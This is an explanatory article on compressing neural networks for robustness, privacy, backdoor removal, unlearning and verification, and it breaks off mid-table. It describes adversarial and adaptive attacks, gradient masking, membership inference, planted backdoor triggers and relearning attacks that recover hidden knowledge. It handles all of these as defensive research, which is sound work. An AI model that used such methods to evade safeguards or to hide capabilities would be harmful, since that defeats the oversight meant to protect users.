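# Using pruning, quantization and distillation for robustness, privacy, interpretability and other goals

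## Pruning, quantization and distillation, and the other jobs they are given

Pruning, quantization and distillation make a neural network smaller and reduce the computing resources it needs. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. Large networks hold billions of weights, and moving them in and out of memory takes time and energy. Pruning deletes some of the weights, quantization stores them with fewer bits, and distillation trains a second network, usually a smaller one, to imitate the first. Engineers use all three to fit language models onto devices with little memory, as the survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes.

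Pruning, quantization and distillation each discard something from the original network, and researchers have wondered whether this loss could itself be useful. They have proposed using compression to make networks harder to fool, erase traces of private training data, remove hidden or dangerous behaviour, and produce networks simple enough for people to understand or prove things about.

### Pruning

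Take a single unit in a network with six weights:

(0.90, −0.05, 0.30, −0.60, 0.04, −0.45)

Magnitude pruning, which *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) counts among the simplest and most effective rules, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. With τ for a chosen threshold:

new wᵢ = 0 if |wᵢ| ≤ τ, and wᵢ otherwise

Engineers often set τ to a percentile of the weights' absolute values, which lets them choose what share of the weights to remove. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are exactly zero. Removing a third of the six weights means setting τ = 0.05, which leaves (0.90, 0, 0.30, −0.60, 0, −0.45). If every input to the unit is 1, its sum is 0.14 before pruning and 0.15 after. Removing half of the weights also removes 0.30, and the sum becomes negative, at −0.15.

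To compensate for damage like this, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed the weights below a threshold from a trained network and then trained the remaining ones further. They repeated the cycle when they wanted a sparser network.

Pruning discards weak connections, but some of them are important. If the second input above is 20 and the others are 1, the weight of −0.05 contributes −1.0 to the sum, more than any other weight does. A small weight can also become important after its neighbours are removed. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes this second problem for magnitude pruning in particular.

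Engineers can also remove weights in groups, which is called structured pruning. A typical rule sums the absolute values of the weights in each filter (a block of weights that detects one pattern in an image) and deletes the filters with the lowest totals.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight and rounds it. Networks usually train with 16 or 32 bits per number, and quantized versions use 8, 4 or even 2. With b bits there are 2^b possible values, hence 2^b − 1 steps from the lowest to the highest. If all the steps are equal, the size of each is

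s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

The six weights run from −0.60 to 0.90, so two bits give s = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. In the scheme that Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe, the grid shifts slightly so that zero falls exactly on it, which puts the four levels here at −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Rounding each weight to the nearest level gives

(1.0, 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5)

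No weight has moved by more than 0.25, which is half a step. But the errors can add up. If every input is 1, the sum goes from 0.14 to 0.50. With eight bits, the step would be about 0.006 and the sum would barely change.

Rounding discards small differences. The weights −0.60 and −0.45 are now the same number, and no one with only the rounded network can tell which was which. Activations can be rounded the same way, and then two slightly different inputs may produce identical values from some layer onwards.

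Engineers quantize a network either after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network and needs at most a small sample of unlabelled data, to choose the range of values to represent. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding while the network is still learning, which takes longer and needs training data but lets the weights adjust to the rounding. Nagel and colleagues recommend quantization-aware training mainly for very low bit widths, where rounding a finished network reduces accuracy too much.

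Rounding makes it hard to train a network with gradients. For each weight, the training program computes the slope of the error and adjusts the weight to reduce the error. But a rounding function is a staircase, flat on each step and broken at each edge, so its slope is zero or undefined everywhere. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, in which the program rounds as normal when it computes the output but ignores the rounding when it computes the slope. Attackers also use this method.

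### Distillation

Distillation, in the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it, starts from a trained network, the teacher, and the probabilities it assigns to every possible answer. A classifier first computes a score zᵢ for each class i and then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Hinton and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a network has a very small chance of mistaking for a garbage truck and a much smaller chance of mistaking for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores are 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. The temperature changes the probabilities as follows.

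| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

At temperature T = 1, the teacher puts almost all the probability on one class, so its output contains little more information than a label. Raising T to 4 gives the wrong classes larger probabilities, and the student (the network being trained) can learn from their ranking that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots. The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and qᵢ are the student's. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

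If the true labels are available, a second term can reward the student for matching those too. The gradients from the softened targets shrink roughly as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the softened-target term by T² to keep the two terms balanced. They also show that when T is very large and each network's scores average zero, the gradient on the student's score zᵢ approaches (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N·T²), where vᵢ is the teacher's score and N is the number of classes. Distillation at high temperature therefore amounts to training the student to copy the teacher's raw scores.

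The student does not copy the teacher's weights. Hinton and colleagues argue that the knowledge in a network is best thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which can stay the same when the network's form changes. The student has no direct way to learn anything about the teacher that the teacher's outputs on the training inputs do not show, including the internal steps by which the teacher reached its answers.

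### The problems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) requires the changed input x′ to be within a distance ε of the original x. For images, this often means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Quantization might seem to help, since rounding could remove a small enough change. Distillation also seemed promising, and *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed defensive distillation, which was the first defence of this kind and also the first to fail.

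Membership inference means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease, where learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease. The attack works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, for instance by giving more confident answers. Shokri and colleagues considered two countermeasures: rounding the model's output probabilities, which is closely related to quantization, and spreading them more evenly, which is closely related to raising the temperature. Pruning and quantizing the weights might also help if the traces of single records are in small weights or late decimal places.

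Researchers disagree about how much a successful membership inference attack matters. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that treating it as the measure of privacy leads people to give up accuracy for needlessly strong defences. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, defend it as a diagnostic because it is the simplest meaningful privacy attack and can reveal a leak that would also permit worse attacks, such as reconstructing the data. The answer depends a lot on how a study measures success. An attack with poor average accuracy still reveals a leak if it flags few people but is nearly always right about them. For this reason, according to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*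 (2026), analysts often look at the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% or 0.1% of non-members.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker in an image or a particular phrase in a text. If the backdoor depends on units that ordinary inputs rarely activate, pruning those units could remove it with little effect on the model's normal behaviour. In distillation, a student that learns only from the teacher's answers to clean inputs might never learn the backdoor.

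Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific capability, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. A model may stop giving the answers while its weights still hold most of what it needs to produce them. A relearning attack, which briefly trains the model further, can then bring the answers back. Deleting weights, or training a new student model that never held the knowledge, sounds more permanent than teaching a model to refuse.

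Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs. Some look for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, such as matching an opening bracket with a closing one. They are interested in pruning because a unit with five incoming connections is easier to study than one with five thousand.

Theorists also use compression to bound the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) review one such result in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. If a network trained on n examples can be compressed to b bits without losing performance on them, the gap is at most of the order of √(b/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting b to a quarter halves the bound.

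These uses all depend on compression removing the unwanted part of the model, but the methods don't ensure this. Engineers tune pruning, quantization and distillation to preserve accuracy on ordinary data, and pruning by weight magnitude is no more likely to remove a backdoor than a rare but harmless skill.

### What counts as evidence

A mathematical proof is the strongest support a proposal can have, because it covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) distinguishes certified defences, which rule out attacks of a stated kind in theory, from empirical ones, which have only withstood certain tests. In privacy research the standard guarantee is differential privacy, a proven limit, written as epsilon, on how much one person's data can change what is released. But a proof holds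 only under its assumptions. A guarantee against small changes to each pixel, for example, does not cover a rotated image. Software can also differ from the procedure in the proof, so auditors attack proven systems too, and an attack that does better than the theorem allows reveals a bug in the program.

Most proposals come without a proof that they work, so researchers test them by attacking them. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker searches for that failure deliberately. But an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If it fools a classifier on 40 images out of 100, the classifier's true accuracy under attack is at most 60%, and a better attack may show that it is lower. Similarly, a privacy attack gives only a lower bound on how much a model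 leaks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so defending it requires showing that no attack can work.

So it matters a great deal how hard the attacker tried. A fixed attack existed before the defence and runs against it unchanged, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Rounding is a case where the two can give very different results.

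Suppose a classifier rounds its single input to the nearest multiple of 0.5 and answers "cat" if the result is 0.5 or more. An input of 0.30 rounds to 0.5, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who may change the input by up to 0.1 can change the answer by lowering the input to 0.20, which rounds to 0. But a standard attack uses the gradient to decide which way to move the input, and it fails here because rounding makes the gradient zero at 0.30. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence hides the gradient in this way but leaves the error within the attacker's reach.

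An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when computing the network's output and ignore it when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues use this idea to build an attack, and note that its simplest case is the straight-through estimator, which engineers already use to train quantized networks.

Carlini and colleagues therefore call surviving a fixed attack "necessary but not sufficient", and see very little value in such tests on their own. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. The distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks also applies outside image classification. For membership inference, *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) separates whether an old attack still works from whether an attacker could still find the signal by changing the statistic. For unlearning, the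 fixed test is a set of quiz questions, and the adaptive test is further training aimed at the missing knowledge.

Even when a paper calls its attack "adaptive", the attack may not test the defence thoroughly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) warns that such attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence, and that many published attempts are incomplete. Researchers usually run the attack on their own defence, and they have little reason to want it to succeed.

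In a typical interpretability experiment, researchers keep a proposed circuit, switch off the rest of the network, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This can show that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the inputs tried. It is weaker evidence for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs, because different computations can give the same output. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. Researchers who explain a pruned or distilled copy therefore still have to show that the original works in the same way, and matching outputs are not enough to show this.

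Finally, some surveys test ordinary compressed models. *UniComp* (2026), for example, runs pruned, quantized and distilled language models through a common set of tests. Surveys reveal the side effects of compression as people practise it, across many models. They provide little evidence of what a method could achieve if someone designed it for privacy or robustness, and they seldom include an attacker who adapts. Comparing the methods is also difficult. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, point out that going from 16 bits to 8 and deleting half of the weights may save similar amounts of memory, but only the deletion removes weights from the computation. A table that treats the two as equal amounts of compression is comparing different interventions.

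## Privacy guarantees from teacher votes and randomized rounding

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a program releases, by requiring every output to be nearly as likely without that person's record as with it. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

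Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failures, often 10⁻⁵ or less. If we ignore δ, ε limits membership inference, because nothing an attacker sees can raise the odds that the record was in the data by a factor of more than e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can reach a confidence of at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 88% when it is 2, and 99.97% when it is 8. A proof with ε = 8 therefore rules out very little, although the true leak may be much smaller than the bound.

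Anything computed from a private release, without going back to the data, is at least as private as the release. So a student model that learns only from privately released labels is private too, even if attackers can read all its weights.

### How the teachers vote

Ordinary distillation gives no such guarantee. A single teacher has learned from every record, and any of them may affect the outputs that the student copies. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, proposed a way to limit this effect, which they named Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. It has four steps:

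1. Divide the private records into parts that do not overlap, and train one teacher on each part, by any learning method.
2. Take an unlabelled input that is not sensitive, such as a public photograph, and have every teacher vote for a class.
3. Add random noise to each class's vote count, and reveal only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of inputs, train a student on the labels, and publish the student while keeping the teachers secret.

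The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a scale b, equal to the average size of a draw. Suppose there are 250 teachers, two classes and noise of scale 20. Each record belongs to one teacher's part, so changing the record changes at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1. Noise of scale b masks a change of 1 in a count at a cost of 1/b, so a query costs at most 2/b, or ε = 0.1. (The experimental section of the paper gives 0.05 for this scale, half of what the paper's own theorem implies.)

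Noise also makes some of the labels wrong. If the leading class is g votes ahead, the other class overtakes it with probability

(2 + g/b) / (4 · e^(g/b))

The table shows this formula's results for a clear vote and a close one, before and after one teacher's vote changes from the majority answer to another.

| Vote | Chance that noise flips the result | Same chance after one teacher switches | Privacy loss if the majority's label comes out |
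|---|---|---|---|
| 180 to 70 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0007 |
| 130 to 120 | 38% | 40% | 0.038 |

The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's probabilities before and after the switch, and ε is an upper limit on it. In the clear vote, the label would almost certainly have been the same without any given record, so an attacker learns almost nothing from the label. The loss in the close vote is more than fifty times as large, though still below 0.1.

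### Adding up the cost

A student needs many labels, and each one adds to the cost. Plain addition gives ε = 10 for 100 queries and 100 for 1,000. A standard composition theorem gives a lower total in exchange for a small δ. With γ = 1/b, it puts the cost of T queries at

4Tγ² + 2γ · √(2T · ln(1/δ))

This gives ε = 5.8 for 100 queries at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 26.6 for 1,000 queries at δ = 10⁻⁶. The second value is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

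Papernot and colleagues reach lower totals by giving credit for agreement. They use a method called the moments accountant, which keeps track of how the privacy loss is distributed instead of assuming the worst case every time. Each query gets a cost α(l) for every whole number l from 1 to 8. The costs add up over the queries, and the final guarantee is

ε = (sum of the α(l) + ln(1/δ)) / l

for whichever l makes it smallest. For any vote, however close, α(l) is at most 2γ²l(l+1), which is 0.36 at l = 8. If q is the chance that noise flips the result, a second bound also holds:

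α(l) ≤ ln[ (1−q) · ((1−q) / (1−e^(2γ)q))^l + q · e^(2γl) ]

The second bound approaches zero as q does. At l = 8, it is 0.016 for the vote of 180 to 70, less than a twentieth of the first bound, which is 0.36. For the vote of 130 to 120, it is higher than 0.36, so the first bound applies. By these formulas, the total ε is 1.6 for a hundred clear votes and 5.3 for a hundred close ones.

The refined total ε depends on the teachers' votes, and therefore on the private data, so publishing it leaks a little information about that data. Papernot and colleagues did not account for this leak in their reported figures. They estimated that publishing ε safely would require adding noise with a scale below 0.5 for one of their datasets and below 1.0 for the other.

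### Accuracy and epsilon in the experiments

In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) replaced the Laplace noise in the voting with Gaussian noise, which produces fewer very large values. This seems to have been a good choice, since *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025), which compares a family of noise shapes, finds the Gaussian nearly optimal for label accuracy. They also added a check before each query is answered. The program adds noise to the leading vote count, and the student gets no label if the result is below a threshold, usually 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. Because the check uses private votes, it also uses some of the privacy budget, about a third to a half in one set of experiments. But it filters out close votes, which use more of the budget and are more likely to be wrong.

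The results below are for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), census records (Adult), and images of 150 typographic symbols (Glyph).

| Data | Voting method | Labels used | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Gaussian with refusals | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
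| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Gaussian with refusals | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Gaussian with refusals | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Gaussian with refusals | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

(For the last student, the text of the 2018 paper gives 73.5% and ε = 1.02 instead.) Papernot and colleagues lowered ε on Glyph to 0.84, with an accuracy of 73.2%, by also skipping inputs that the student already classified the same way as the teachers.

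Much of the privacy in these figures comes from agreement among the teachers. With the standard composition theorem, ε for two of the Glyph students would have been 8.42 and 10.14. PATE is likely to give a much weaker guarantee, or refuse many queries, on data where the teachers often disagree.

The students do surprisingly well with few labels. In the 2016 experiments, a single MNIST teacher was right 84% of the time and the noisy vote 93%, yet the student reached 98% because it also learned from thousands of unlabeled public images. The main alternative to PATE, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise at every training step. It had reached 97% on MNIST with ε = 8, from a weaker starting network. The MNIST accuracies in the PATE experiments come from only 1,000 test images, so a lead of one percentage point is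 ten images, and PATE's lower ε is better evidence for it than its higher accuracy.

Later reviews give PATE some further support. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a comparison in which PATE did better than DP-SGD at the same privacy budget. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) cites a comparison of models that generate synthetic data, in which PATE often did better if the sensitive data could be split effectively.

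PATE uses a very reduced form of distillation. Papernot and colleagues also tried the usual form, showing the student the ensemble's probabilities for all classes, at temperatures of 1 and 5. The student became slightly more accurate, but not enough to justify the loss of privacy from revealing so many numbers. The features that make distillation informative also cause it to leak private information. PATE's privacy proof depends on splitting the data among the teachers and adding noise to their votes.

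### Teacher votes for text

All these experiments have at most 150 classes. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of candidates, and a paragraph takes a hundred or more picks, each of which would be a query. With so many candidates, the noise alone can determine the winner. The largest of 50,000 Laplace draws of scale 20 is typically about 210, so a token with 180 of 250 votes would usually lose to one with no votes.

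*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies ensembles to text generation and sets the amount of noise according to how much the models' outputs differ. It guarantees PAC privacy, which limits how well an attacker can infer the data when the data come from an assumed distribution. Differential privacy makes no assumption about the distribution, so its ε can't be compared with the numbers in a PAC guarantee.

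### Rounding with random levels

Quantizing a model's weights does not by itself make the model differentially private, because ordinary rounding is deterministic. Suppose a weight would be 0.24 without a certain patient's record and 0.26 with it. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.5 always gives 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An attacker who knows all the other records can then tell from the rounded weight whether the patient's record was used, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy unless δ is 1, which guarantees no privacy. Few records will change a rounded weight this way, but differential privacy has to hold for every record.

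Researchers have therefore added randomness to quantization, mainly for federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without uploading their data. Each device computes a gradient and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of the data from the gradient, so keeping the data on the device is not enough for privacy. Sending gradients also uses a lot of bandwidth. In *cpSGD*, Agarwal, Yu and colleagues (2018) estimate that one update for a medium-sized language model, with over ten million weights, takes about 38 megabytes.

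In cpSGD, each device rounds its gradient and adds binomial noise, which is the number of heads in a series of coin tosses minus the expected number. Gaussian noise would turn the rounded values back into arbitrary decimals and undo the compression. Whole-number noise also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The sum of binomial noise from many devices is also binomial, so each device can add a small share, and users don't have to trust the server to add the noise.

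To match the error of Gaussian noise at a constant level of privacy, cpSGD needs about log₂(1 + d/n) bits per weight, plus a term that grows very slowly, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of devices. The logarithm comes to 1 bit when there are as many devices as weights, and about 13 bits for ten million weights and a thousand devices. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, instead use a whole-number version of the Gaussian distribution. They report essentially the same accuracy as when a trusted server adds the noise, with fewer than 16 bits per value.

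In these two systems, the rounding saves bandwidth and the noise provides the privacy. The rounding slightly weakens the privacy guarantee, which Agarwal and colleagues account for with extra terms in ε. Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023) get the privacy from the rounding itself in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*.

Choosing at random between the two nearest levels would not be enough. With levels at 0, 0.5 and 1.0, a value of 0.24 can become 0 or 0.5 but never 1.0, so an output of 1.0 rules it out completely. Youn and colleagues make the levels random as well:

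1. If the values lie between −c and c, extend the range by Δ on each side and place m evenly spaced levels on it.
2. Always keep the two outermost levels, and keep each of the others with probability q.
3. Find the nearest kept level on either side of the value and choose one of the two at random, with the closer one more likely. The probabilities make the average output equal to the true value.

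If 0.5 drops out in the second step, 0.24 can become 1.0, and in this way every value can produce every level. The extension matters because a value of exactly c would otherwise always become c. For a single number from a single device, Youn and colleagues prove that

ε ≤ ln(2(1−q)²(1 + c/Δ)) + m · ln(1/(1−q))

The bound rises with the number of levels, so coarser quantization gives a stronger guarantee here. But the guarantee is weak at the settings of Youn and colleagues' main experiment. With 16 levels, q = 0.42 and Δ = c, the bound is about 9.0 for a single number, and a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Their numerical comparisons are more favourable. The measured leak from the sum over many devices, which is all that secure aggregation reveals to the server, is smaller than with the best earlier method. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the models were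 also more accurate than with that method, though less accurate than without privacy. Youn and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of many devices and of whole gradients to future work.

### Ordinary rounding under a weaker definition

Deterministic rounding can still make membership inference harder on average. *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a score from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means no attack does better than guessing, even if the attacker has the weights and knows the training method and the distribution of the data. The score covers all possible attacks, as differential privacy does, but it averages over random datasets and records. A procedure can therefore score close to 1 without being differentially private, and someone with an unusual record may be exposed even though most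 people are safe.

Their theory starts from the fact that rounding leaves a finite number of possible models. With one bit per weight and d weights, there are 2^d. Suppose one of these has a clearly lower expected loss than all the others. Then almost any training set will lead to that model, and the model reveals almost nothing about which records someone used. If two models are nearly tied, a few records can decide between them, and the choice gives information about those records. Aubinais and colleagues measure this with

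r = ½ · min over rivals k of (average gap in loss)² / (variance of the gap)

The gap is the difference in loss between rival k and the best model on one example. The theorem implies that the score's distance from 1 shrinks at least roughly as fast as e^(−nr) as the number of examples n grows. If the closest rival's loss is 0.1 higher on average and the gap has a standard deviation of 1, r is 0.005, and e^(−nr) is 0.61 for 100 examples and 0.007 for 1,000.

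The proof has several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and training minimizes the average loss on them.
- The gap between the best and second-best models may shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.
- Only a finite number of rivals matter in the limit, and the differences in their losses are not redundant (the covariance matrix is invertible).
- Extreme losses are rare enough, which is mostly a technical condition and easy to meet if the loss has an upper limit.

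The condition on the gap looks the most demanding. A large network has far too many rounded versions for anyone to list them and check that no two of the best are almost tied. The theorem also gives no figure for a particular model trained on a particular dataset. Aubinais and colleagues use r to rank quantization methods and estimate it from versions of the model saved during training.

On small synthetic problems, the ranking agreed well with one from a classifier trained to detect training-set members, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. On molecular data, rounding to two or more bits preserved accuracy but did not improve privacy. Restricting each weight to −1, 0 or 1 improved privacy but lowered the accuracy score by about 10%. None of the quantizers tested was both accurate and highly secure.

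### Whose data the proofs protect, and at what cost

PATE's guarantee covers one record, but a person may have several. If a hospital has ten scans of a patient, split among ten teachers, that patient's data can change ten votes, and the privacy loss from a query may be ε = 1 instead of 0.1. The split has to keep each person's data together, as *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* specifies. The federated methods avoid this problem when they count everything on a device as one record, as Youn and colleagues do. People may also want different amounts of protection. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes versions of PATE that copy less cautious people's records to several teachers, or give more cautious people's records to fewer teachers.

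PATE requires public inputs, which get no privacy protection. These inputs also need to resemble the private data. In the PATE experiments, they came from the benchmark's own held-out images or records, so they matched the private data about as closely as possible. A hospital that has to use scans from another country or another type of machine may get a less accurate student, though its patients' privacy guarantee would be the same.

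Splitting the data also leaves each teacher with less to train on. The 5,000 Glyph teachers had about 13,000 images each because the full set had 65 million. A hospital with a few thousand records would have to choose between a few teachers, which allows little noise, and many bad ones. The review of private machine learning that found PATE ahead of DP-SGD also describes a variant that samples the public data with a nearest-neighbour method to avoid the split.

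The loss of accuracy probably falls most heavily on rare cases. The Glyph students were at least six percentage points less accurate than a model without privacy, and Papernot and colleagues suspect that uneven class sizes and wrong labels were responsible. Few teachers will have seen many examples of a rare class, so they are likely to disagree about it. The program does not answer queries on which teachers disagree, so the student probably gets fewer labels for rare classes.

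## Proofs that become possible when a network is made smaller

Some proofs require analyzing the network itself, and for a large network they take too long or give a bound too loose to be useful. Compressing the network can make these proofs feasible. Researchers have used compression to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer, that a controller avoids a particular mistake, and that a network's error on new data stays below a certain level. PATE's privacy guarantee does not require small networks, because it depends only on the teachers' votes and the noise added to them.

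### Why verification is slow

An exact verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a maximum change ε, and either proves that no allowed change makes the answer wrong or finds one that does. This would be easy if networks only multiplied and added, because linear programming, a standard method, could then find the worst change. But most networks also apply a ReLU to each sum z, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

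ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

The verifier therefore works out the range of values that z can take. For the earlier unit with weights (0.90, −0.05, 0.30, −0.60, 0.04, −0.45), z is 0.14 when every input is 1. If each input can change by up to ε, z can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 2.34. With ε = 0.05, z stays between 0.02 and 0.26, so the ReLU has no effect and the verifier can ignore it. With ε = 0.1, z can range from −0.09 to 0.37, and the verifier may have to treat positive and negative z as separate cases.

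Each uncertain unit doubles the number of cases, so 8 units give 256 cases and 20 give 1,048,576. Solvers can often rule out many cases at once, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to be easy to verify. They started with a small network for MNIST digits, with about 4,800 ReLUs, and used adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has altered. They then added four measures, one after another:

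1. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero.
2. Pruning of all weights smaller than 0.001.
3. Pruning of ReLUs that are nearly always on or nearly always off. If a ReLU is positive for fewer than 10% of the training images, its output becomes zero, and if it is negative for fewer than 10%, z passes through unchanged.
4. A stability term in the training loss, −tanh(1 + u·l), where u and l are the upper and lower limits of z. The term is small when u and l have the same sign.

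The table shows the results for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Uncertain ReLUs per image | Average solving time | Test accuracy | Images proven robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 99.17% | 19.0% |
| + weight penalty | 505 | 22 s | 99.00% | 82.2% |
| + small weights pruned | 503 | 12 s | 98.99% | 89.1% |
| + ReLUs pruned | 278 | 6.4 s | 98.94% | 91.6% |
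| + stability term | 101 | 0.5 s | 98.68% | 94.3% |

(The first network had an hour per image and only 100 test images. The others had two minutes per image and 10,000 images.)

Pruning small weights left the number of uncertain ReLUs almost unchanged but halved the solving time, probably because the solver had fewer variables. All five networks classified about 95% of images correctly under a strong attack, so the first network was probably about as robust as the last, and the four measures mainly changed how much the verifier could prove.

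Test accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the stability term raised the share of images proven robust from 7% to 20%, but test accuracy fell from 51% to 40%. A competing method by Mirman and colleagues, which replaces exact verification with an approximation that needs less computation, proved 35% of images robust with a test accuracy of 54%, although for slightly smaller changes and on only 500 images.

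### Networks with one-bit weights

A binarized network has weights of −1 or 1 and activations with only two possible values, so each unit essentially counts how many of its inputs have particular values and compares the count with a threshold. For example, a unit with weights (1, −1, 1) might turn on when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, where each x is 0 or 1. This happens exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" are true. The network can therefore be written as a long logical formula. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, can then search for an adversarial example or prove that none exists.

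*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) did this for a network that had hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 units and classified 95.7% of MNIST digits correctly. The formulas had 1.4 million variables on average. With five minutes per image and changes of at most one grey level per pixel, the solver reached an answer for 180 of 200 digits, though the answer was often an adversarial example. On a version of MNIST with photographs behind the digits, the solver reached an answer for 191 of 200 images and proved 138 robust. When pixels could change by five levels, it reached an answer for 104 and proved only 3 robust.

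Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, made verification much faster with a solver that handles counting conditions directly and with training that sets many weights to zero. Solving time depended heavily on which layers had the zeros. They compared two small MNIST networks with similar accuracy, one with 81% of its weights at zero and the other with 84%. In the 81% network, the two convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many places in the image, were only 16% and 40% zeros, and solving took 756 seconds per image on average. In the 84% network, these layers were about 90% zeros, and solving took an average of 0.002 seconds.

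The main comparison is with the networks of Xiao and colleagues, which have the same layouts. The small layout has two convolutional layers and the large one has four. Each cell below gives the binarized network's result first, then the ordinary network's.

| Data and allowed change | Layout | Test accuracy | Images proven robust | Total time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.4% / 98.7% | 89.3% / 94.3% | 0.02 s / 5.5 s |
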